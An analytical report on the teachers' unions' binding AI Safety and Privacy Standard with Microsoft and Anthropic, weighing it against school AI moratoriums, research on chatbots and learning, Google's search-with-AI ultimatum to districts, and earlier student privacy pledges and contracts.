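Josh Golin, who runs Fairplay, worries that schools will see good privacy terms as a reason to use the product. Fairplay hoped the agreement would not "fool schools" into thinking generative AI was safe and effective for children. *An Uncomfortable Union* objects to the whole relationship, arguing that the companies ultimately want to push AI into schools and replace teachers.

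The workshop in San Antonio gives some idea of what the money pays for. About 50 teachers spent three hours of a Saturday trying ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and two tools designed for schools. They watched AI grade classwork instantly and turn lesson plans into podcasts. One first-grade teacher kept saying "amazing" and left with a plan to make illustrated flashcards. The trainer told the room that AI, "like it or not, is part of our world".

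The World Socialist Web Site isn't quite right that the Academy's goal is to train teachers on its funders' products, because Gemini belongs to Google, which is not a funder. Weingarten had approached OpenAI partly so that the training would not depend on one company's tools. But the workshop seems to have promoted AI in general, even while staying neutral between brands. Robin Lake, who directs the Center on Reinventing Public Education, a research organisation, told Gecker that such programmes are "run by companies that have a stake". Smith agreed that teachers should keep a "healthy dose of skepticism" about technology companies.

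The NEA, the larger union, has been more cautious about taking money. It accepted only $325,000 from Microsoft to develop short online courses for at least 10,000 members in the first year. Its senior director of education policy, Daaiyah Bilal, said the union was "very mindful" of what a technology company gains when people learn about its products.

The AFT can reply that it is hardly acting like a salesman. Mulgrew supports New York's moratorium even though he helped announce the Standard. He told Sparks that trained teachers should examine the AI materials before the city considers lifting the moratorium. If schools followed the union's advice, Microsoft would lose most of its youngest users.

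Still, the union has sometimes praised its funders before they had earned it. In December 2025, nine months before Microsoft signed anything binding on privacy, an AFT press release cited Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI as examples of companies that work with communities. Such praise is valuable to a company that wants to sell to schools, so Golin's concern seems justified even if the union's motives are good. The union could reduce the problem by stating, wherever it promotes the Standard, that the agreement is not a judgement on whether a product helps children learn.

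### Who chose the union to write the rules?

Voters elect most school boards, but a parent who dislikes the Standard's 180-day limit for deleting chats cannot vote out Weingarten or Smith. Weingarten said in May that parents "must have a real say" in how schools use technology, yet no parents' organisation signed the agreement.

The World Socialist Web Site adds that the union did not consult its members or let them vote on the deal. The criticism is only partly fair. The AI plan that convention delegates adopted in July included a binding privacy standard, and AFT's *Resolutions adopted at Convention 2026* (2026) lists a resolution on preparing for the age of AI. These delegates, who represent members, had endorsed the goal, though that is different from approving thirty pages of contract terms.

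Some conservatives distrust the partners for other reasons. In an earlier letter to Microsoft, which the Senate Commerce Committee published, Senator Ted Cruz criticised the AFT's agreement with NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. The agreement gave teachers, students and their families free access to the ratings, which Cruz considered biased against conservative outlets. His complaint wasn't about student data, but a Republican school board that shares his opinion of the union may be reluctant to adopt a contract with Weingarten's signature on it, even if it likes the terms.

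The Standard does not govern any school by itself, which is the best answer to the democratic objection. An elected board can adopt it, ask Microsoft for something stricter or ignore it. Most of the duties fall on Microsoft. Weingarten has said that the union will "keep fighting" for federal and state laws, which would mean the decision was no longer hers.

The objection becomes much stronger if schools must exclude companies that refuse to sign, as Weingarten proposed in May. A contract that a union negotiated in private would then help determine which products public schools could buy. A legislature or school board could reasonably impose that condition, but it should first read the contract and hear from parents and other companies.

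### What is new about it

Unions more often deal with AI by negotiating with employers. Weingarten told Sparks in May that AI would be an issue in "virtually every contract negotiation" that year. The teachers' union in St. Paul, Minnesota, an AFT affiliate, had recently added language on AI to its contract. Its president, Leah Van Dassor, said she would welcome AI that made her job easier, as long as people were "still making the deep decisions".

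In a labour contract like St. Paul's, the union and the employer agree on rules for the people the union represents. The contract can limit how the district uses AI in managing teachers, but it can't bind the company that makes the software. The Standard does bind the company, but it leaves the district free to use AI much as it likes. A teacher would need a contract like St. Paul's if she were worried that AI will grade her pupils' work or judge her own, and an agreement like the Standard if she were worried about where her pupils' essays go.

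When Microsoft and the AFL-CIO announced their partnership, GeekWire discussed it alongside the year's other labour negotiations, including the strikes by Hollywood writers and actors. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 settlement stopped studios from requiring writers to use AI, but left unresolved whether companies could train models on their scripts. The AFT won a ban on AI training without striking, and from a company that does not employ its members. Professional scripts are probably worth more to an AI developer than fourth-grade essays, so Microsoft had less to lose.

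The Standard is unusual because a union and a vendor drafted terms for the vendor's contracts with school districts, largely to protect children who belong to neither organisation. A small district benefits from this, since it could never have won thirty pages of concessions from Microsoft on its own. But negotiators tend to look after the parties taking part. The AFT, for instance, obtained a promise of legal defence that the Standard does not give districts. If a few superintendents and parents had joined the negotiations, the agreement might have been more generous to them.

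The union and Microsoft disagree about how much AI young children should use, but their alliance suggests that a union's approval has become more valuable to the company. In 2023 Microsoft offered workers meetings with its developers, and in 2026 it accepted terms that a district can enforce in court. Other unions could try the same approach wherever an employer buys AI that handles other people's private information. The AFT also represents nurses, and hospital records are at least as sensitive as school records.

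## Do privacy rules answer the objections to AI in schools?

Privacy rules answer only some of the objections. The Standard limits what Microsoft can do with a pupil's essay, but many parents and child-safety groups would oppose classroom AI even if no company kept any of the pupils' work. They doubt that chatbots help children learn, and some think young children should not use them at all. The research so far supports some of these doubts, though it also includes cases where AI helped.

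### The case that privacy is the wrong question

Josh Golin of Fairplay made this objection on the day the unions announced the Standard. According to Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI*, he said the deal "elides the most important question of all", which is whether schools should give students AI products. Even a product that stores no data could do a child's thinking for her.

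Golin wants schools to pause all generative AI products for five years, until researchers can determine whether they are safe and useful for young people. In *Welcoming LA Schools’ Ban on Student GenAI Use on School Devices* (2026), Fairplay says it leads the national campaign for this pause, which would cover preschool through twelfth grade.

More than 250 child-safety experts and groups had already called for a moratorium on AI in schools in April 2026. Gioino reports that their major reasons included the training of AI on student data, the tracking of students, and AI decisions that no person reviews. Privacy is therefore part of what the campaign wants, and the Standard deals with all three concerns to some extent.

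Kelly Clancy, the New York parent who called the Standard "a giant nothingburger", objects that it does too little about AI's effects on students' learning and well-being. Her concerns began a few years ago, when her son, then in fourth grade, told her that his class was phasing out physical books in favour of AI-powered reading assessments, Keierleber reported. In 2025 she joined other parents to demand a moratorium. A good data contract might have let her find out where her son's reading scores went, but it would not have stopped his class from phasing out the books.

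Golin also dislikes how the Standard protects privacy. He wants industry-wide rules that state attorneys general and families can enforce in court, because he thinks schools can't police a contract. A better privacy law would address that complaint, but it would not settle whether a seven-year-old should be talking to a chatbot.

### What New York and Los Angeles restricted

Both districts announced their restrictions on 2 September 2026. New York had proposed looser rules in March. Its draft guidance put almost all student use of AI in a "yellow light" category and left the decision to individual teachers, Tech Policy Press reported. After an outcry, the schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that the draft "missed the mark".

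According to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, the city's moratorium covers student-facing generative AI from 2-K, the programme for two-year-olds, through eighth grade. Some news reports describe it more broadly, as a moratorium on AI throughout the city's public schools. High school students keep limited access. They must all take two 45-minute lessons on how AI works, its risks and its proper uses. Some can also use AI tools under supervision in career programmes, or in one of five district-approved pilots.

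The pilots are small. Students spend about 15 minutes a week on Quill, which gives practice in reading and using evidence, and about 20 on Edia, a maths coach. The NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026) limits the pilots to 50,000 students and five classes per high school. The moratorium affects nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of the city's enrolment, so at most about one high school student in six can join a pilot.

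The Los Angeles school district restricted AI in every grade, but only on its own devices and accounts. Before September, students aged 13 and over could use approved AI tools after completing a lesson on digital citizenship. The district has now blocked generative AI on laptops and tablets for an estimated 378,000 students, Dale reported in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*. A spokesperson told K-12 Dive that the restrictions would apply while the district reviewed instructional use and safeguards.

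| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Grades | Moratorium from 2-K to 8; limited use in 9–12 | All |
| Tools | Any software with student-facing generative AI; companion chatbots in every grade | Generative AI on district devices and accounts |
| Duration | 2026–27 school year | 2026–27 school year |
| Exceptions | Assistive technology for students with disabilities; necessary tools for English learners; high school career programmes and pilots | None in Dale's report |
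| Review | Advisory coalition reports in April 2027 | School board committee meets until April 2027 |

New York still lets teachers use AI to plan lessons if the district has approved the tool. They may not use it to grade work, monitor behaviour, or decide a student's placement or promotion. That is stricter than the Standard, under which an AI can grade an essay if a person can review the result.

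A Los Angeles student can still do her homework with a chatbot on her own phone, and the district can't prevent it unless she signs in with her district account.

A district that bans AI still needs privacy rules for the software it uses to enforce the ban. The Los Angeles district enforces its restriction on Chromebooks with a web filter called Lightspeed, which can also record "app usage to the second", according to Douglas Le, the district's interim chief information officer. The district plans to show this information to families, teachers and the school board. It may help limit screen time, but it is also a very detailed record of what each child does.

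The idea of a moratorium may spread. Candidates for Chicago's school board have been lining up to sign a pledge for a three-year one, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026).

### Why Mulgrew supports both

Asked about New York's moratorium, Mulgrew said his union did not consider AI from kindergarten through eighth grade "appropriate at this point in time", Gioino reported.

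That is consistent with his support for the Standard. The moratorium determines which students may use AI this year, while the Standard limits what Microsoft may do with data from anyone who uses its educational products. Even in a second-grade classroom, a teacher can use AI to plan lessons and might upload pupils' work. Mulgrew's example of a worried parent was about a teacher's use of AI. The Standard would also matter if the city lifted the moratorium.

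For now, the Standard would protect few conversations between New York students and chatbots, even if the city added the terms to its contract. The moratorium rules out most of those conversations, and none of the five high school pilots uses a Microsoft product.

The city's approval process currently checks software for data privacy and security, but the district says it still has to build its capacity to assess bias and teaching effectiveness. For now, a tool can pass without anyone knowing whether students learn from it. The mayor's office has promised a broader review that will consider evidence of learning.

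### What the studies have found about learning

Golin said in September that "there is no evidence that AI products are effective teaching tools for children." Mayor Zohran Mamdani said that, apart from industry-sponsored research, he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary or middle school students (Fortune, 2026).

The most useful record for checking these claims is a Stanford review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), which includes only studies designed to show cause and effect. When Walker, Fesler and colleagues updated it in November 2026, they found 52 such studies, up from 20 in March. Forty-two of the 52 test AI that students use themselves. Most of the new research took place in colleges and universities, and only five of the new studies of student use were in American schools.

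Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help students who use it to understand new material than students who have it do their work. Neither use consistently improves learning. They also found that students often enjoy working with AI without learning more from it, so a class's enthusiasm is weak evidence that a product helps students learn. Nobody has yet shown that the learning gains last.

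A trial in Sierra Leone produced one of the better results. Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI enrolled 1,763 students from 48 seventh- and eighth-grade maths classes and randomly chose half the classes to use Gemini, Google's chatbot (*Teaching with Gemini*, 2026). For eight weeks, teachers in those classes built half their lessons around Gemini's Guided Learning feature, which asks questions more often than it gives solutions. Students worked in pairs, and the teacher set the goals and led a discussion afterwards.

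Scores in the Gemini classes rose by 0.258 standard deviations relative to the others, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.49. Students who were already good at maths gained the most. Google was testing its own product, although it hired an outside firm to write and run the exams. The trial compared AI lessons with ordinary lessons in a country short of qualified teachers, so the same product might help less elsewhere. The trial also can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the pair work and the lesson structure.

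American results are more modest. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The researchers randomly assigned some grades to use Khan Academy's maths exercises with Khanmigo in daily remedial sessions, while other grades kept their usual mix of teaching and software. Maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year. The researchers estimate that students who took part for the whole second year gained 0.14.

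The tutor may have had little to do with these gains, which were about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without AI. The median student sent Khanmigo no messages on two-thirds of practice days. Students usually didn't ask it for help even in sessions where they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology was "ready to go" for a keen student who wanted a good tutor, but most students do not use it that way.

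A shorter experiment in the same district better isolated the AI's effect. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, gave more than 6,000 middle school students the same maths software, with or without an AI tutor. Students with the tutor worked more slowly but recovered better from mistakes. A week later, they scored no better overall on a short test. Among students who had to get three answers in a row right before moving on, those with the tutor scored about three percentage points higher on a question about the first exercise they had practised, though this result was only marginally significant.

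The best-known unfavourable result comes from Turkey, where Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied about 1,000 high school students practising maths. Students who used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did better during practice but 17% worse on a later exam without it, according to Walker and colleagues. A version that withheld answers and gave teacher-prepared hints largely avoided the harm. But Oreopoulos and colleagues point out that its users did no better on the exam than students who had never had AI.

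The same problem may be affecting homework. Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) examined 3.2 million interactions with ALEKS, a maths platform, from before and after the release of ChatGPT. They compared word problems with graph problems, which are harder to paste into a chatbot. After the release, older students spent less time on word problems when unsupervised. On later supervised questions, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by about 25% relative to graph problems. The researchers couldn't observe who had used a chatbot, but the pattern is hard to explain otherwise. If students are using chatbots on their own phones, blocking AI on school laptops will not stop them.

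Teachers' use of AI has risks too. Sungu and colleagues (2026) gave some Turkish teachers a chatbot for planning and assessment, in a trial with 193 teachers and 2,816 students. Those teachers' students became less motivated and less confident, although nobody had told them about the chatbot. Average exam scores did not change, but scores fell among students of the lower-performing teachers. The teachers mostly used the chatbot to generate materials and made few revisions. This is only one study, but it gives the AFT's Academy a reason to test how its courses affect students. New York's moratorium wouldn't address the problem, because it doesn't cover lesson planning.

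Golin's claim is too strong. Besides the Sierra Leone trial, Walker and colleagues include two studies in which American sixth graders who used Coursemojo, an AI reading and writing program, scored higher on state tests than similar students who did not. Neither study randomly assigned students. Mamdani's version is closer to the evidence, since the Tennessee trials, funded by foundations and research councils, found little benefit for middle schoolers attributable to AI.

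There is hardly any evidence on younger children. Where Walker and colleagues give a grade for students who used AI themselves, the youngest are in fifth grade. Anyone who claims to know how a chatbot affects a second grader's learning is extrapolating from teenagers and undergraduates. This lack of evidence is a fair argument for caution, but it weakens claims of harm as much as claims of benefit.

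### The case against bans

In *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?*, an opinion article from October 2026, former Google executive Jaime Casap argues that bans can discredit useful software along with the rest. His example is Amira, a program that listens to children read aloud and notes their hesitations and errors. New Mexico introduced it to screen pupils from kindergarten through second grade so that teachers could help struggling readers early.

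In its first school year, Amira flagged 16.7% of first graders as showing signs of dyslexia, in line with national estimates. The previous computer-based test had flagged 45%. Casap says that many of those children were wrongly labeled, often because English was not their first language. If he is right, the state can now spend its money on the children who need help. But a lower rate doesn't prove that the new test is more accurate. The state would also need to know how many children with dyslexia the test missed, and whether the children it flagged have dyslexia.

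Casap accepts that neither New York's policy nor Los Angeles's covers Amira, because it isn't a generative tool, but he fears that legislators will stop making the distinction once "AI" becomes the enemy. He also points out that the alternative has faults. When he was a child learning English in New York, he writes, schools sorted pupils like him by teachers' impressions. His comparison with measles, where parents rejected settled science, goes too far, because the case for most classroom AI, unlike the case for teaching phonics, is not well established.

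The New Mexico dispute is also largely about privacy. Los Alamos and Santa Fe paused the screener after parents raised concerns that the company was using children's voice recordings to train commercial products. A firm contract on training and deletion might have kept the test in use. The Standard could not have helped, since it covers only generative AI, and so far only from Microsoft and Anthropic. But restricting training has a drawback, because speech recognition sometimes fails children with unfamiliar accents, and a developer would need recordings of those children to fix it. Parents could be asked for separate permission to use recordings only for that purpose.

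Microsoft's answer to sceptics is that AI's effect on learning depends on supervision. Spelhaug told Keierleber that AI can hinder students when schools use it "in a casual way", without teacher oversight, but could be valuable when it helped them dig deeper into their materials. The Turkish and Sierra Leonean trials fit that view fairly well. However, Keierleber's article links his remark to a Cambridge report that note-taking works better than AI. The report appears to be about a trial with 344 English students aged 14 and 15, in which those who studied with only a chatbot understood and remembered less than those who took notes, whether or not the note-takers also used a chatbot.

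The best test of close supervision is a trial with 165 students in five British secondary schools, which Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a maths platform, describe in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). An expert tutor checked every message the AI drafted before the student saw it. The tutors approved 76.4% of the drafts with at most a character or two changed, and the students did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors. Spelhaug's argument is reasonable, but the evidence for it doesn't yet extend to the supervision most classrooms can provide, because a teacher with thirty students cannot check every message.

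Bans are also hard to enforce. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) describes a ban as very difficult technically because companies are building AI into so many of the tools students use. Google's dispute with districts over switching off its AI features is one example. A ban at school may also affect students unequally. A teenager with a laptop at home can still use a chatbot, perhaps badly, while a classmate who relies on a school device loses the chance to learn to use one with a teacher's supervision. New York's literacy lessons address this a little. Julie Samuels, who runs the industry group Tech:NYC, praised the city's policy but asked it to give high school students more than an hour a week with career-related AI tools.

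A moratorium can also delay the evidence that officials need to end it. Mamdani promised to spend the year studying AI's effects, but all five pilots are in high schools, so by April 2027 New York's advisers will have learned almost nothing about how AI affects the younger students whom the moratorium covers. Khanmigo students practised for at least half an hour a week over two years and gained only slightly, so the effect of a few months of 15-minute sessions in the high school pilots may be too small to measure. A small, carefully supervised trial in a few middle schools would have been more informative, if parents had agreed to it.

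### Which objections a contract can meet

A privacy contract is a good answer to parents who fear that a company will train on their children's essays, sell them or keep them for years. A district can forbid all three and sue if the company breaks the contract. The contract can also ban some dangerous features, as the Standard does with companion-style chatbots. Golin's point about the burden on schools still applies, because a small district with no lawyer may never enforce its rights.

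Contracts would need different terms to address the doubts about learning. A district could make renewal depend on an independent trial in which students who used the product later do better on work without AI than classmates who used ordinary materials. The Standard has no such requirement. Its fairness study only compares groups of students, so it would not detect a product that serves them all equally badly.

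Strict privacy rules might even slow this research down if districts are not careful. Oreopoulos and Low could see how little students used Khanmigo only because they had the students' messages, matched to records of their exercises. The Standard stops Microsoft from using such records for its own research, but the district owns and can export them. A district that wants to know whether a product works should arrange from the start for independent researchers to study those records under tight controls.

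Some objections would remain even if the results were good. A parent may want her seven-year-old to learn to read from a person and a printed book, whatever an AI tutor does for test scores. An agreement with a vendor can't settle that question. Elected school boards are better placed to settle it, though they can be bypassed too. In Los Angeles, staff announced the restrictions at the first meeting of the board's AI committee. The committee's chair, Kelly Gonez, was as surprised as the parents, although she largely agreed with the restrictions.

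## Can company agreements become a rule for the whole industry?

By early December 2026, Microsoft and Anthropic, which both fund the Academy, had signed the Standard. Google, the leading supplier of technology to American schools, had not signed it. In November, Google gave districts an ultimatum about AI that the Standard probably wouldn't have prevented.

### Anthropic's agreement

The AFT and the UFT announced Anthropic's agreement on 10 November, and it took effect the same day (Modan, 2026, *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions*, K-12 Dive). Elizabeth Kelly, who runs the company's work on beneficial uses of AI, said it could support teachers only "if teachers, students and school systems trust us", much the same reason Microsoft had given for signing.

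The contract is 29 pages long, compared with 31 for Microsoft's, and follows the same template. It calls the company an "AI Provider" throughout, so another company could sign it with few changes.

| | Microsoft | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 9 September 2026 | 10 November 2026 |
| Main products covered | Educational AI tools for students and staff | Claude for Teachers, for staff |
| Existing district contracts, as announced | Smith said the protections would reach every district | The AFT says the terms apply automatically |
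| Existing district contracts, in the signed text | On request | On request |
| Length | Two years, to September 2028 | Two years from signing |

Both contracts define covered products the same way, but in practice Anthropic's covers fewer conversations with children because Claude for Teachers is for school staff.

The contract may not cover some teachers either, because the definition requires users to sign in "under an agreement between the educational entity and the AI Provider". If a teacher opened her own free account, her district probably could not use the Standard to enforce Anthropic's promise not to train on that account's data.

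It is also unclear how the terms reach districts that already have a contract. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions sign binding AI safety and privacy agreement with Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the union's press release, reports that the Standard "automatically applies" to Anthropic's existing agreements with districts that use Claude for Teachers. According to the AFT (2026), this makes the rules enforceable in "thousands of U.S. K-12 schools". But the text that the National Academy for AI Instruction and Anthropic signed offers the protections "upon request within 90 days", and binds the company only for customers that have opted in. Microsoft's contract has the same clause, and Smith also described it more generously than its wording supports.

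Both accounts of Anthropic's agreement could be true. The company uses one set of school terms nationwide, so it could cover every district at once by adding the Standard to them, but the signed text doesn't require it to. A district that wants to rely on the protections should ask Anthropic to confirm in writing that the district's contract now includes them. If the 90 days began on 10 November, Anthropic has until 8 February 2027 to make the protections available.

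### OpenAI

In September the unions said they wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to sign next, Gioino reported. Only Anthropic appears to have done so, since Keierleber named it on 2 December as the one company that had joined Microsoft. According to Weingarten, OpenAI had agreed to the union's standards "in principle" by May, but districts can't enforce an agreement in principle.

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teachers in November 2025, it said that by default it would not train its models on what teachers entered. A default is weaker than a contractual ban because the company can change it.

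The Academy has some influence over OpenAI if it chooses to use it. Under the Standard's preamble, vendors that cannot meet the requirements "are not eligible to serve the Academy". If the Academy keeps teaching with ChatGPT, as it did in San Antonio, while OpenAI stays out of the agreement, other companies will reasonably conclude they can ignore the eligibility rule.

The Standard would also leave out much of what students do with OpenAI's products, even if the company signed it. It would not apply to a 16-year-old who uses a personal ChatGPT account for homework, because no school agreement covers that account.

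### Google's ultimatum over search

Google matters more than OpenAI here because schools depend on many of its other products. Chromebooks are in about 80% of American classrooms, according to ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026), and many teachers run their lessons through Google Docs and Google Classroom.

At the start of the school year, Los Angeles disabled AI Mode, the conversational version of Google's search engine, on students' devices. In early November, Google announced that from January 2027 it would block search for K-12 students unless their district turned it on, and that the only version available would include AI. In LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools*, Chris Phillips, who runs Google's education business, said that a school that wanted AI off had "the choice to not have Search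 on at all".

Google soon clarified that schools could switch off its Gemini chatbot and Gemini Notebook while keeping search, but could not remove AI Mode or AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. The threat was limited to search, but students use search for research and assignments in almost every subject.

Merod (2026) writes in *How are schools responding to Google’s AI Search controversy?* that Los Angeles responded by blocking AI Overviews as well, reportedly with another company's app. At a meeting on 13 November, Kelly Gonez, the school board member who chairs its AI committee, accused Google of trying to "hold school districts hostage". She noted that the announcement came soon after the country's two largest districts had restricted AI. Google has said it can't take AI out of its search products, but the Los Angeles block suggests that a district can at least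 hide the summaries. Google may mean that it doesn't want to maintain a separate search engine for schools.

In late October, before the announcement, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked Google to explain its research on AI in schools (Keith, 2026, *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools*). Senator Edward Markey afterward demanded that Google reverse the policy, CBS News reported on 9 November in *Google faces mounting backlash for controversial AI school policy*.

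In a letter on 1 December, 39 Democratic lawmakers asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Google "is using its search monopoly to entrench its AI products" (Charles, 2026, *Dem Lawmakers Accuse Google of Strong-Arming Schools and Demand a Federal Investigation*). Competition lawyers call this tying, which means that a company that dominates one market makes customers take a second product to get the first. The accusation is more plausible because a federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The lawmakers also asked the FTC to look for unfair or deceptive practices and violations of privacy law.

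The three representatives who led the effort, Greg Casar, Becca Balint and Pramila Jayapal, also wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They asked him to let students search without AI and to say what data the company's education tools collect. Incoming members of Congress sent Google a separate letter, according to a press release from Casar carried by Targeted News Service.

Parents from eight states sued Google the same day. They are seeking a court order to remove Gemini from Google's education products, and are not asking for money. In a statement that day, Google addressed the lawsuit but not the lawmakers, saying that it gives schools "control over the technology in their classrooms" and would review the parents' claims.

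In November Google had defended the policy itself by saying that educators worried about students using AI to shortcut their schoolwork. It is therefore making Guided Learning, which takes students through a problem step by step, the default in school search. That is probably better for learning than a search engine that gives students the answer. Keeping search off until an administrator enables it is also a cautious default. But Los Angeles wanted search without AI, and Google's controls don't include that option.

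### If Google had signed the Standard

The Standard would probably not have prevented this dispute. Its definition of covered products excludes general-purpose search.

A district could argue that Guided Learning is an educational product, because the definition covers "services or features" and Google is adding this feature for schools to its search engine. If it counted as one, the ninth principle would apply to it. Microsoft's *AI Safety and Privacy Standard Fact Sheet* summarises that principle as "No feature creep and no vendor lock-in", which is very close to Los Angeles's complaint.

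Even then, the district would have the right to refuse the feature, which Google already offers, since Los Angeles can refuse AI by going without search. To win the dispute, the district would need Google to promise to keep supplying the old product to customers that turn down the new one, and the Standard contains no such promise. Its rules against lock-in help a district export its data and leave, but not stay on its existing terms.

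If Google had signed, the Standard would have limited what it could do with data from its educational AI products. But the parents and school officials in this dispute mostly object to having the AI in classrooms at all.

### The Student Privacy Pledge

Amelia Vance, the privacy lawyer, told Keierleber that the Standard was far from the first industry-led effort to set common terms. She used to direct student privacy work at the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that helped create the best-known earlier effort.

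The forum and a software trade association launched the Student Privacy Pledge in October 2014, about a week after California's governor signed SOPIPA. Fourteen companies signed at first, including Microsoft and Edmodo, and more than 400 eventually did, including Google. Signatories promised not to sell students' personal information or use it to target advertising, and to use it only for educational purposes that a school or parent had authorised.

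Districts did not sign the pledge, so they could not sue under it. Its legal force came from consumer protection law. If a company breaks a public promise, the FTC can accuse it of deceiving customers, and state attorneys general have similar powers.

Regulators made little visible use of the Student Privacy Pledge. In December 2015 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complained to the FTC that Google had broken the pledge by collecting students' browsing data through Chromebooks. Google denied it, and the FTC never announced any action. When the agency pursued Edmodo in 2023, it relied mainly on COPPA.

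The forum could also expel a company, but it did not do so for almost eight years. In August 2022 it removed Illuminate Education after a breach exposed the records of about 820,000 current and former New York City students. By then New York's schools had already discovered the problem, and expelling the company could not recover the records.

The pledge and SOPIPA contained similar promises and began within days of each other. The forum retired the pledge in 2025, while SOPIPA, which a legislature had enacted, is still in force. This is a discouraging precedent for a standard that companies can leave with 60 days' notice.

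Discussing a White House pledge on AI education, Vance had already told Education Week (2025) that she would prefer "fewer pledges and more proactive action", with the federal government checking companies' claims about safety and effectiveness. She considered the AI companies' funding for the Academy more meaningful because it came with a dollar amount. The Standard is even more concrete because a district that adopts it can go to court. But it shares the pledge's main weakness, which is that companies have to volunteer.

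### The contract many districts already use

The National Data Privacy Agreement is less well known than the pledge but probably more useful. The Student Data Privacy Consortium, a network of school systems, states and vendors, published it in 2020 so that districts would not each have to write their own contract. Its core terms are the same in every state, and a separate section covers each state's legal requirements. Northshore School District's 2024 contract with Microsoft has the same title.

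Other districts can adopt the form through an attachment called a general offer of terms. Suppose a maths software company signs the agreement with a large district and also signs the offer. A small district in the same state can then accept the same terms by adding its own signature. The small district avoids paying a lawyer to negotiate a contract, and the company doesn't have to negotiate again. The Standard has nothing quite as simple, though it requires companies to create an "expeditious" process for requests.

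Its original version suits AI less well, because the drafters finished it two years before ChatGPT came out. A vendor may use identifiable student data only to provide the service or for other purposes the agreement authorises, which would generally rule out training a general-purpose model. But the vendor may use de-identified data for research and development on its educational products. A company could read that as permission to train an AI tutor on essays with the names removed, a practice the Standard forbids.

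In other ways, the older form is stricter. Vendors promise not to re-identify de-identified data, a promise Microsoft does not make under the Standard. They must delete student data within 60 days of a district's request, compared with 180 under the Standard. The district can audit a vendor's privacy and security measures, usually once a year. The form applies to whatever services the district lists in it, which can include general-purpose software if the vendor agrees.

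A district that already has this agreement should therefore add the Standard's ban on training and keep the agreement's shorter deletion period, which the Standard allows. The consortium could also add the ban to the national form, which might protect more students than having another famous company sign.

### How a contract standard spreads

Purchasing power is the most promising way to turn company agreements into a rule for the whole industry. A company that agrees not to train on students' work has to pay to separate that work from its other data. Once it has done this for New York City, it can offer the same protection to a district in rural Vermont at little extra cost. A few large buyers can therefore set terms for thousands of small ones that could not have demanded them.

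Most districts negotiate with vendors separately. The Federation of American Scientists' *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails* describes thousands of them doing so, often without the expertise to judge sophisticated vendors' claims about accuracy or security. Some simply accept the vendor's terms. The federation argues that statewide standards would give districts more leverage and lower companies' costs, because vendors would no longer face different demands from each district. Vendors could then compete on how well they protect privacy.

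Competition may also persuade companies to sign. A district choosing between two similar chatbots can favor the vendor that accepted the terms over the one that refused them. Anthropic signed two months after Microsoft, but it was already one of the Academy's funders and had endorsed the principles earlier, so its decision is weak evidence of how competition would affect a company with no ties to the union.

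Google would be a better test, and it has less reason to worry about losing school districts, because replacing Chromebooks, Classroom and years of stored documents would disrupt a district for months. Search is easier to replace, and schools are already considering other providers. Jack Kelanic, the chief information officer of the Los Angeles district, told a board committee that the district wasn't bound to Google's products. If enough districts switch search engines in January, Google might decide that a version without AI is worth maintaining after all. Microsoft, which owns the rival search engine Bing, would gain from such a switch.

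### What stops it

Many districts will never ask for the terms, and the districts that most need protection are the least likely to employ someone who reads contracts. Companies could solve this problem by making the Standard part of their ordinary school terms, as the AFT says Anthropic has done.

Companies that refuse to sign lose very little. The Academy can decline to work with them, but Google has its own plan to train teachers and doesn't need the Academy's. A union can criticise a company that stays out, but only districts and governments can keep the company's products out of schools.

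Small vendors might want to sign but be unable to afford the certifications and yearly security tests. A first SOC 2 audit commonly costs tens of thousands of dollars, not counting staff time. Microsoft could easily afford that, but a six-person company with a good reading app might have to choose between the audit and another programmer. If districts made the Standard a condition of purchase to protect pupils' data, they could also help large companies keep their market share.

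The drafters could reduce this burden without weakening the privacy rules. The ban on training and the limits on collection should apply to everyone, since a small company can keep those promises as easily as a large one. The certifications a company needs could depend on how much data it holds and how sensitive that data is. Start-ups should also have at least as much time to get certified as Microsoft has for ISO 42001.

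Many small vendors also build their products on another company's model. Anthropic's signature would not automatically cover a start-up's maths tutor built on Claude, because the Standard excludes general-purpose products for software developers. The start-up would have to sign for itself and make sure that Anthropic, as its subcontractor, followed the rules too. Small companies could join more easily if the large ones offered developers a version of their models that already met the Standard.

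### What a statute would add

A statute would apply to Google and OpenAI whether or not they signed any agreement, and it would cover pupils whose districts had never heard of the Standard. It could give a public agency the power to investigate and impose fines, so that a small district would not have to sue Microsoft alone. It also would not expire in 2028 unless lawmakers chose to let it. The union and its critics at Fairplay agree that a law is needed.

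The statute could also define covered products more sensibly by tying the ban to the school login, which would protect an essay in Google Docs as well as one in an educational chatbot. But the statute would not settle the search dispute unless it also required companies to offer schools a version without AI. Antitrust law might achieve that, but such cases take years, and the policy takes effect in January.

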